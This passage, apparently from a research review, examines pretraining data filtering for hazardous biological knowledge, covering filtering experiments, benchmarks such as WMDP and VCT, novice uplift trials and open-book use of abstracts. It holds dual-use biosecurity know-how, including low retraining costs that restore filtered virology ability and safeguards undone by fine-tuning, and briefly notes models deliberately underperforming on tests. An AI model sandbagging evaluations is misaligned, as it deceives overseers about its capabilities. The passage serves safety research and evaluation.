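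Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month, which found a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a language model to score every document in a corpus for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed the documents above a cutoff and trained matched pairs of models of an undisclosed "medium" size. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples.

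At the chosen cutoff, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent. The researchers call this a 33 percent reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance. With four options per question, random guessing would score 25 percent, so:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The calculation is reasonable, since random guessing would score 25 percent. But two thirds of the measured knowledge remained after filtering, and the unfiltered model had scored only 8.7 points above chance, which left little room for a drop. Filtering did not significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, code, prose, or ordinary chemistry and biology.

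Chen and colleagues also found that it is hard to choose a filter without training models on its output. They tested several classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on artificial examples of harmful and harmless documents, and a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. But when they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, a model trained on the filtered data showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that real documents differ from the artificial ones. A developer that relies on the bound needs to know which documents matter, and a classifier that scores well on a sorting test may not identify them.

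### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford argue that a model can learn an ability from short passages, and they tested whether a finer filter works better. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. The filter was meant to keep the models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology, which made the task harder because the two subjects overlap.

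A document filter removes a whole page if a classifier labels it medical, while a token filter works on individual words and phrases. In the stricter version of the token filter, the researchers replaced each medical token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict it, leaving the rest of the page intact. The choice of filter matters because medical and non-medical text often appear in the same document. About 77 percent of documents in their corpus contained at least one medical token, and about half of the tokens in the documents the document filter removed were not medical.

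For the largest model, token removal caused an estimated 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The slowdown is the inverse of the compute ratio, so an unfiltered model could reach the same loss as the token-filtered model with one seven-thousandth of the compute, a ratio of about 0.00014. For document filtering, the ratio is about 0.03.

These figures are not directly comparable with those of Roland and colleagues, who follow a single unfiltered model through its training. Rathi and Radford instead fit a line through the final losses of unfiltered models of different sizes. They trained each model on an amount of data roughly proportional to its size, so computation rises with about the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, their largest unfiltered model used about 900 times as much computation as their smallest, so the 7,000-fold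 slowdown appears to depend on extending the line well below the smallest model. The exact number is therefore less reliable than the conclusion that the filtered model predicted medical text extremely badly.

Loss also exaggerates the advantage of token filtering, because the filter directly stops the model from being trained to predict medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore gave the largest models questions from medical exams. Both kinds of filtering brought scores close to chance on two sets of exam questions, so a 30-fold slowdown was enough to make these small models fail. The two filters differed more clearly when the models answered health questions in their own words. Another language model judged the token-filtered model's answers to be about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's, while document filtering reduced correctness less.

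Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology but not in more distant subjects. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for text containing medical knowledge, while a developer wants to remove whatever text improves the dangerous ability. Those may be different texts, as the influence studies of mathematical reasoning suggested. These experiments therefore support the facts reading of the bound better than the procedures reading. They show that a model trained without medical text knows little medicine, but such a model may still be able to learn a general method of diagnosis from pages about repairing engines.

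### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

A filter that misses half of the relevant data may reduce a model's ability very little. Roland and colleagues tested this by hiding the labels on half of their corpus, so that the filter could remove only labelled material. The filtered model's average compute ratio on the forget domains was 0.85. This result fits the earlier finding that scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of data.

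Rathi and Radford found a similar sensitivity when they added errors to their classifier's decisions. When the classifier made few errors, even a small increase made filtering substantially less effective. Starting the filter 40 percent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this also makes the model worse at other subjects.

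Roland and colleagues propose another way to cope with missing labels. Their method adds a small module to a model for each sensitive subject and steers what the model learns about that subject into it. The developer can later switch a module off. With half the labels missing, this gave a compute ratio of 0.60 on the forget domains, well below the 0.85 for filtering. They think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text about that subject. Identifying every relevant document may therefore matter less if the developer can also control where in the model the learning happens.

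### The gap widens with scale

Three studies found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as the models grow. If more capable models could work out what the filter removed, the gap should shrink instead. The widening gap is the strongest experimental evidence for the bound.

Rathi and Radford found that both token and document filtering became more effective as their models grew. Roland and colleagues found the same trend across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their corpus included virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, each making up 0.25 percent of the text. For the filtered models in the scaling test, they kept virology and removed the other three subjects. The compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew, while performance on virology and general text did not decline.

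Their explanation is that small models are still learning how language works, which they can learn from any text. Larger models have already learned most of that, so more of their remaining improvement comes from knowledge of particular subjects. A filtered model cannot get this knowledge from the rest of its corpus. The researchers also included general scientific papers in the same format in every model's corpus, so a filtered model did not fall behind just because it had never seen a scientific paper. But at the two largest sizes, they trained each kind of model only once.

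The third study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), uses models of proteins instead of text. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published it in October 2026. The researchers trained versions of ESM-2, a model that learns to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. The versions ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and the researchers trained some of them without any proteins from viruses.

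One test compared the models' rankings of mutations by effect with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. On viral proteins, increasing the size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation by 0.196 for the unfiltered model but only 0.071 for the filtered one. On other proteins, the two improved by almost the same amount. The larger filtered models did not learn the missing biology from the proteins left in their training data.

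A widening gap does not mean that a larger filtered model is less capable than a smaller one, though. Suppose that C is the amount of training computation, and that the losses on a forbidden subject are

unfiltered loss = A × C^(−α)

filtered loss = B × C^(−β)

where β is smaller than α because the filtered model improves more slowly. Setting the two losses equal gives the amount of computation with which an unfiltered model would match the filtered one:

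matching computation = (A / B)^(1/α) × C^(β/α)

If β is half of α and the filtered model gets 100 times as much computation, an unfiltered model needs only 10 times as much as before to match it. The compute ratio falls to a tenth of its earlier value, even though the filtered model has improved. The protein results follow this pattern, with the filtered model gaining 0.071 while falling further behind.

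This matters for capability thresholds, which are defined by a model's absolute ability, not its ability relative to another model. Filtering may delay when a developer's models reach a threshold but not prevent them from reaching it. The evidence also covers only models up to 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models learn a dangerous ability from the few samples the filter misses.

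### A loss concentrated in one viral family

An average over the forget domain can hide large differences within it. In the protein study, one virus family, Retroviridae, which includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5 percent of the largest filtered model's total loss of performance in predicting viral sequences. This figure covers only families with at least 20 sequences in the test.

The mutation test showed a similar pattern. Filtering lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124, but the drop was 0.342 for Retroviridae and only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The average therefore overstates how much filtering worsened the model's predictions about mutations in influenza's family.

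Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering tended to cause the largest losses in the virus families where the unfiltered model did best. The unfiltered model predicted Retroviridae sequences most accurately, so its accuracy could fall furthest there. A small effect on another family may mean that the model had never learned much about those viruses, rather than that it could learn about them without the data. ESM-2 is also worse at predicting viral proteins than several other protein models.

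The researchers also compared narrower and wider filters. Removing only proteins from human-infecting viruses removed 0.11 percent of the corpus, while removing all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 4.8 percent. The wider filter removed 42 times as many entries but did only about 1.6 times as much damage to viral predictions at 650 million parameters. The narrower filters mainly affected predictions for the families they removed. This suggests that a model needs data from a family to predict its proteins well, and that data from related viruses is a poor substitute. The finding offers some support for the five-level scheme of Bloomfield and colleagues, which restricts only the most hazardous biological data.

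Other evidence suggests that filtered biological models may retain more than their outputs show. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP), describes tests on Evo 2, a genome model whose developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms such as animals and plants from its training data. A simple program trained to make predictions from Evo 2's internal activity did about as well on tasks involving harmful viruses as a similar program that used an unfiltered model.

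However, the unfiltered model was ESM-2, which has a different design and learned from different data, so we don't know how well Evo 2 would have done without its filter. Maiwald and colleagues also used the internal activity of their matched pairs of models to predict which parts of a protein touch each other. Filtering lowered accuracy on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points at the largest model size. This loss is small, which means much of this ability did not depend on having seen viral proteins. According to the Princeton post, Evo 2's predictions are still too modest and unreliable to weaponise easily.

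### What it costs to restore the ability

If removing data prevents a model from learning a subject, training the model on that data later should teach it the subject. The cost of this matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Maiwald and colleagues measured how much computation their filtered protein models needed to match unfiltered models of the same size at predicting one large group of viral sequences. They estimated that the most expensive case cost $47 to $79, and the other dollar figures below use the same rate. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

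| Model size | Computation to recover | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $1 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

Every model recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used to pretrain it. The token count doesn't include the work of finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant protein data is public. Some ability also returned without viral data. Further training on measurements from non-viral proteins closed 63 percent of the gap between the largest filtered model and the unfiltered model's original score in predicting viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

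Researchers disagree about how the amount of retraining needed for recovery changes as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less retraining to recover, as a proportion of their pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found that this proportion increased with model size, and they note the contradiction. They had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens because such models learn faster. Their larger models did learn faster at each step, but they also had a larger gap to close, which outweighed the faster learning.

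Part of the disagreement may come from differences in experimental design. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same number of tokens, so any increase in the tokens needed for recovery also increases their proportion of the pretraining total. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, so the proportion can fall even if the number of tokens needed for recovery rises. The studies also cover different kinds of data, so a single experiment that varied model size and pretraining length separately would help to resolve the disagreement.

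The results of Roland and colleagues have a similar problem. Their larger filtered models resisted retraining better, but they retrained every size on the same small sample, about half a million tokens per subject. As model size increased, this sample became a smaller share of what the unfiltered model had seen, so some of the added resistance may reflect relatively weaker retraining.

Undoing data filtering still costs little in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues had shown that their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted far more retraining than models with earlier safeguards, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing that filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. Filtering's advantage over other safeguards also varies. For Rathi and Radford's largest model, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading method of removing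 knowledge after training, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

Easy recovery is consistent with the bound, because the ability returned when somebody supplied relevant data. But it limits what a developer can conclude from a filtered model's low score, which measures the model only at release. A forecast of what people will do with an open-weight model also has to consider the data they can add.

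### Why Anthropic chose other safeguards

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, gave a less favourable account of filtering in a 2026 post on X. Wei agreed that filtering is attractive because developers have less reason to worry about people tricking a model or stealing its weights if the model knows little about a dangerous subject. But Wei wrote that filtering out only information directly related to chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on what Anthropic's models could do in those areas.

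Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought further progress would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry data that models would become much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that check for harmful requests and answers while people use the model, partly because it can update them more easily.

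O'Brien replied that accounts from inside companies are useful, but that people should see more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. Wei had given no scores, model sizes or description of the filters. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether its tests resembled textbook questions or practical work. He also asked whether it had replaced the discarded documents with harmless material on related subjects. In his own project, replacing discarded documents with general biology material had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

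The published results are compatible with both accounts. Chen and colleagues reported a drop of 2.9 points, which fits Wei's description of a small effect. O'Brien and colleagues achieved a much larger effect, but they chose to remove too much rather than too little, and discarded more than 8 percent of the documents in their corpus. They checked that their models still knew biology at high school and college level, far below what a research scientist needs. The main disagreement is therefore about how much knowledge a developer can remove before the model loses its scientific value, and no public experiment has measured this in a leading model.

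O'Brien suggested that a developer could avoid much of this trade-off by offering two models. Most people would use a filtered model, while registered biologists would get a version trained further on the missing data. Wei conceded that filtering might be more worthwhile for subjects with few legitimate uses.

One commenter in the forum discussion, rather than Wei, claimed that Anthropic had filtered Claude Opus 4's training data to keep the model below a capability threshold, but could not show conclusively that this had worked. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make such weapons, but the quotation does not mention filtering. They also list Anthropic among several developers that have publicly mentioned filtering without saying precisely what they removed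 or how they judged the result. According to Fortune, OpenAI, for example, wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of an open-weight model.

O'Brien has since written in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he worries his paper "painted a too rosy picture" of filtering. He still thinks filtering prevents a model from learning a subject, but considers it insufficient for models whose weights anyone can download.

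## What tests of hazardous knowledge measure

Researchers used closed-book tests to evaluate the main experiments on filtering training text. These tests are the natural choice if a model's abilities depend on its training data. A tester can ask a few hundred questions and use the share of correct answers to estimate how much of a subject the model learned, whereas nobody can read a list of learned facts from its weights.

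An opinion poll works in the same way and has the same kind of error. If a model knows a share p of a subject, and a test has n questions drawn at random from it, the score will typically miss p by about

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that knows half the subject, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points with 1,273 questions and 4.8 points with 107. Real tests are also limited because experts choose the questions and deliberately leave out the most dangerous material. This makes them proxy benchmarks, which test safer, related knowledge in place of a hazardous ability that nobody can test directly. A forecaster who relies on one assumes that the score reflects knowledge and that the knowledge would help somebody do harm.

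### Three tests of biological knowledge

The biology set of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test from 2024, has 1,273 questions written by specialists, with four options each. Its six topics include the history of biological weapons, modified viruses, and reverse genetics (making a virus from its genetic sequence). One question is about which viruses can carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. O'Brien and colleagues, who used the set to test their filtered models, describe it as a measure of factual knowledge, not of the ability to cause harm.

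The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question offers four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of success on a question with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance on one with ten, compared with 1 in 4 on WMDP.

Leading models outscored experts on VCT in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the best model's score as 43.8 percent, compared with 22.1 percent for virologists answering questions in their own specialities. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives newer scores for 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions in the July 2026 version of VCT that need no images. GLM-5.2 led with 56.4 percent, Reflection's Beam scored 52 percent, and experts scored 21.1 percent.

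The scoring rule exaggerates the difference in judgement behind this gap. Suppose a question has seven statements and mistakes on different statements are independent. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80 percent of the time will get all seven right on 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, of questions, while someone who is right 91 percent of the time will do so on 0.91⁷, or 52 percent. So an 11-point difference in accuracy on single statements could account for the whole gap between the experts and Beam.

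LAB-Bench is a wider set of biology research tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes two parts of it, ProtocolQA and SeqQA. For ProtocolQA, the test's makers introduced errors into published laboratory procedures by changing or omitting steps. The test-taker reads about a hypothetical bad result and picks the correction that would fix it. SeqQA has 15 kinds of task involving genetic sequences, and testers run it both with and without specialised software.

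In a 2026 study that used models from mid-2025, models working alone correctly answered 60.5 percent of a set of LAB-Bench questions, but the format made the questions easier. *LABBench2* (2026) presents a successor in which models write their own answers and often have to find or read a document first. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percent, depending on the model.

### How a score can mislead

A person who knows no biology can score 46 percent on WMDP's biology set by always choosing the longest answer, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found this shortcut while preparing their experiments. Their unfiltered model scored 53 percent on the full set, only 7 points more than a person using the shortcut would, and their strongly filtered model scored 40 percent, 6 points less.

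To find out how many questions had this weakness, the researchers showed three language models the four answer options without the question. The models chose correctly 50 to 55 percent of the time. All three were right on 405 questions, whereas three models guessing at random would all be right on about 20. The models might have seen the answers during training, so the researchers included one whose training data reportedly ended in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, and it did best of the three.

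O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions, which left 868. The unfiltered model scored 73 percent on the removed questions and 43 percent on the rest. Filtering still lowered the score on the rest to about 34 percent, so shortcuts do not account for the effect of filtering.

Removing these questions may also discard some evidence of real knowledge. In one question, about the role of an enzyme in influenza viruses, the correct option is the longest, but it is also the only accurate description of what the enzyme does, so a model that knew some virology could recognise it without seeing the question. The score on the 868 questions is therefore a cautious estimate.

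The other correction was to score each answer separately, by measuring how probable the model finds it as a continuation of the question:

score of an answer = (1/m) × [log P(token 1 | question) + … + log P(token m | question and earlier tokens)]

Here m is the number of tokens in the answer, and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Every extra token lowers the total, so without dividing by m, short answers would tend to win. If a 4-token answer has a total of −8 and a 10-token answer has a total of −15, their scores are −2 and −1.5, and the longer answer wins.

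This method cannot handle options such as "all of the above", so the researchers dropped 197 questions and kept 1,076, on which the filtered models scored at about chance. The researchers also disturbed the models' internal activity in ways designed to produce correct answers. This worked surprisingly well when the four options were shown together but not when each answer was scored separately, and the researchers suspect that the disturbance led the models to use shortcuts specific to multiple-choice tests. Separate scoring may also be biased. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured common sentences when it was uncertain, and a model that is uncertain about a biology question may likewise favour the answer with the most familiar wording.

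Scores can also be too low, because a model may have the knowledge but be unfamiliar with the test's format. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by training two of their models, one filtered and one unfiltered, on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both gained about 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the gap between them.

Reflection AI's instructions used a dollar sign to mark where the chosen letters should go, and some models copied it into their answers. The scoring program counted these clear answers as missing until the company found and fixed the error. VCT marks a response wrong if it runs out of space before reaching an answer. It also marks refusals wrong, so a model trained to refuse dangerous questions can look ignorant. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that models can deliberately underperform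 on tests.

### Recall, troubleshooting, practical skill and long tasks

Somebody trying to make a dangerous virus would need to recall facts and troubleshoot failed experiments. They would also need practical skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination. They would have to carry out a long task by choosing materials, completing many steps in order and starting again when something went wrong.

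A closed-book score can measure recall once the testers have dealt with shortcuts. It can also measure the written part of troubleshooting, which is all that VCT and ProtocolQA cover. In both tests, an expert has already noticed the problem, described it in technical language and supplied the possible explanations. A novice looking at a dish of dying cells has to decide which details matter before asking a question. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) makes a similar criticism of tests built from images that scientists selected for publication, because everyday laboratory results are more ambiguous. It instead uses 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data.

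Written tests don't measure practical skill, and knowledge scores are a poor guide to performance on long tasks, even those done entirely on a computer. Beam scored 61 percent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), the highest of 13 models. HPCT is similar to VCT but covers the pathogens that biosecurity experts consider most worrying. Beam came eleventh on a task in which models used software to design pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join together. These rankings are rough, because the top five models on the knowledge test were within one point of each other and the design task had only ten targets. Still, a forecaster who knew only the knowledge scores would have expected Beam to do better. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduced the design task, argues that expert-level answers to questions don't show whether a model can complete work that involves many steps and tools.

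*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends that evaluators separately measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) already separates two of these abilities, with one test for troubleshooting laboratory procedures and another for hazardous knowledge.

### A trial in a laboratory

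An uplift study can test whether models with high scores actually help users. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran one in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. The control group of 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers chose these models partly for their high scores on VCT and ProtocolQA.

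The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

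The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

This is weak evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the chances of success on each task multiply. If people had a 40 percent chance on each of three tasks, 6.4 percent of them would complete all three. Raising each chance to 50 percent would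 raise the total to 12.5 percent. In a group of 77, about ten people would finish instead of about five, and a little random variation could hide that difference.

The more detailed results suggest that the benefit of using models is probably real but modest. The success rate at growing cells was 68.8 percent with models and 55.3 percent without, and people with models succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A combined analysis of all five tasks estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

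Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and those with access to models found them less helpful as the weeks passed. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may lack the knowledge to ask good questions or recognise bad answers, and that some practical skills are easier to learn by watching.

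*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) offered a different explanation, based on the participants' conversations with the models. It examined the DNA assembly task, which begins with choosing the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them. This can be done entirely on a computer, so a model should be able to help. The trial had counted 56 people in the group with models as requesting the correct pieces, but only 12 went on to assemble the DNA correctly, which seemed to show that most of them lacked practical skill.

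Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, just 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. If we count only those 29, the success rate at the bench rises from 21 to 41 percent. The models often gave wrong advice, and they did worse when the questions were poorly written. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

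This matters for forecasting because better models can remove an obstacle caused by bad advice, whereas a lack of manual skill would be slower to change. The practical obstacle remains in the reanalysis, since 17 of the 29 people still failed. But the reanalysis implies that models with excellent scores on troubleshooting questions were bad at a necessary step that needed no laboratory.

### A fourfold gain at a computer

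Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect using many of the same models. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments and worked only at computers. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions from six tests, including VCT and LAB-Bench, and alternated between using models and using the internet alone. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, did longer tasks involving programming or experimental design, and each used either models or the internet alone throughout. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

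Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, or to about 3.5 times its original level. The researchers call this 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 5 percent accuracy the odds are 0.053, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18 percent. The 1.4 from the laboratory trial is a ratio of success rates, so it should be compared with 3.5 rather than 4.16.

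The novices even beat the experts on some tests:

| Test | Novices with internet | Novices with models | Experts with internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The comparison makes the novices look somewhat better than they should, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The VCT scores also give no credit for partly correct answers. With seven independent statements per question, a rise from 5.1 to 27.7 percent corresponds to a rise from 65 to 83 percent in the share of single statements judged correctly. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that gives partial credit, and the people with models scored higher on it too.

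The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the LAB-Bench questions, models alone scored 60.5 percent and novices using them scored 42.2 percent. Most of the novices' gain may therefore have come from passing on the models' answers, though they missed some correct answers the models could give.

On one of the longer tasks, a virology design problem, the novices with models did no better than the internet group, scoring 53.4 percent against 58.2 percent. Everyone had received the scientific paper that described the method, which Zhang and colleagues suggest changed the task from finding information to interpreting it. The result is hard to rely on because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But if the explanation is right, much of the uplift on the other tests came from models supplying facts that the internet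 group could not find.

### Why the results differ

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift with a simple ratio:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

For VCT in the computer study, U is 27.7 / 5.1, or about 5.4. For completing the three core tasks in the laboratory, U is 5.2 / 6.6, or about 0.8. Both studies used models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the difference cannot be explained by one study using stronger models than the other.

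The most important reason is that the two studies defined success differently. In the computer study, people answered the same kinds of questions that developers use to test models, and a novice who copied a correct answer from a model got full credit. In the laboratory, people had to use the answer to produce living cells or correctly assembled DNA, and an error at any stage could spoil the result.

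The computer study also gave participants well-written questions for the model, while participants in the laboratory trial had to write their own. The laboratory trial's wide margin of error accounts for some of the difference too, but probably not all of it, because its upper estimate of 2.62 for a typical task is still below the roughly 3.5-fold rise in accuracy in the computer study.

Some tests use written plans, which fall between answering questions and doing laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in a controlled trial. Earlier trials found less uplift. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, an OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild and statistically insignificant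 benefit from GPT-4.

In a recent Reflection AI trial, twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic influenza virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3. Both models had scored more than twice as high as experts on VCT, but 17 of the 20 plans scored zero, and one person using Kimi K3 earned about 85 percent of that group's points. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot establish this, because uplift is a comparison with what people could do without the model, and no group worked with the internet alone. Beam also refuses many dangerous requests, so some of the zeros may reflect refusals rather than a lack of useful knowledge.

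### The case for keeping knowledge tests

Knowledge tests can be expensive to build, but a developer can then run them on a new model at little cost and get results that others can repeat. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and worked on the laboratory trial, puts the cost of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and VCT at an estimated $0.4 million, compared with $1.9 million for the trial. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

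A test loses some of this advantage if models soon outgrow it. METR notes that developers used to cite below-expert scores as a reason to rule out serious risk, and that models now beat experts on most biology tests, often within months of a test's release. A high score is still informative if the test has no easy shortcuts and its answers were not in the training data, because a model is then unlikely to do well without knowing the subject. The developer learns that a filter has failed, or that lack of knowledge will no longer hold the model's users back. A low score has many more possible explanations, including refusals, formatting errors and deliberate underperformance.

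Vaccaro and colleagues hope to get more from the scores by using them to predict uplift. They suggest fitting an equation to past human trials:

U ≈ β₁ × (score on test 1) + β₂ × (score on test 2) + …

Each β is the change in uplift when the score on that test rises by one point. A developer could then estimate a new model's uplift in a day and keep human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. But the two 2026 studies used largely the same models, and therefore largely the same scores, and U was about 5.4 for answering VCT questions and 0.8 for completing the laboratory tasks. Each kind of task would need its own equation, and so far there are too few trials of laboratory work to fit one.

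METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check what the test results mean, while developers continue to test every model in between. This would suit models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can strengthen the safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected, but not open-weight models, which the developer cannot recall.

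## Learning from information in the prompt

Users can paste a research paper, a manual or laboratory notes into the prompt along with their question. A fact that appears only in the prompt can determine what the model writes. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model does a task better because of information or examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

A model can use information in its prompt, which limits what a forecaster can infer from the training corpus. A developer might search the corpus carefully and correctly conclude that a fact is missing, but a user can then supply that fact in the prompt. The corpus still matters because the model learned to understand text by training on it. The forecaster needs to know how well a model can use new material on a subject that its corpus left out.

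### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the models they had trained without text on hazardous biology. They took 1,000 research paper abstracts from the collection that had supplied their filter's list of terms, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write multiple-choice questions from them. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could already answer, and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models took the test both without the abstract (closed-book) and with it in the prompt (open-book).

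The filtered models scored close to chance on closed-book tests but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model on open-book ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining difference may exist because a model does best when the information is in both its weights and its prompt. That would fit the finding that the nanochat models used a passage better when their corpus also contained the answer.

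So the filter removed what the models knew about the subject but left most of their ability to read about it and use what they read to answer questions. This is not surprising, since the models could learn to read from the more than 90 percent of documents that the filter kept.

But the test required only a modest form of this ability, because each abstract contained the answer and the model always received the right abstract. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to a search that never returns misleading or conflicting results. Someone trying to make a virus would have to work from many documents, some of which leave out steps or disagree, and make decisions based on how earlier steps turned out. A model that can pick the right answer out of a paragraph may be far from able to guide such a project. The test also doesn't measure uplift, because the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone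 with the abstract, who would not need the model.

Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activity on harmful text, stopped models, including those with filtered training data, from using the abstracts. But every model was vulnerable when the researchers fine-tuned it on the relevant biology and then supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for this weakness. A company that runs a filtered model on its own computers could connect it to a database of sensitive papers only when a trusted scientist is using it. Other users would get the model without that knowledge, unless they found and supplied the papers themselves.

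### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Examples in a prompt may improve a model's performance by showing it which familiar task the user wants, or by teaching it something new. Only the second is a serious problem for the training-data bound, because a model that recognises a familiar task is still relying on what it learned from its training data.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognising a task from learning it by changing the labels in the examples. One of their tasks was to classify text as positive or negative. In one version, they labelled the examples at random, so a favourable film review might be labelled negative. A model could still recognise the task from the reviews and the two labels, but it could not learn which label went with which review. In another version, they replaced the labels with meaningless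 ones, such as 0 and 1, assigned afresh for each prompt, so a model had to learn from the examples what each label meant.

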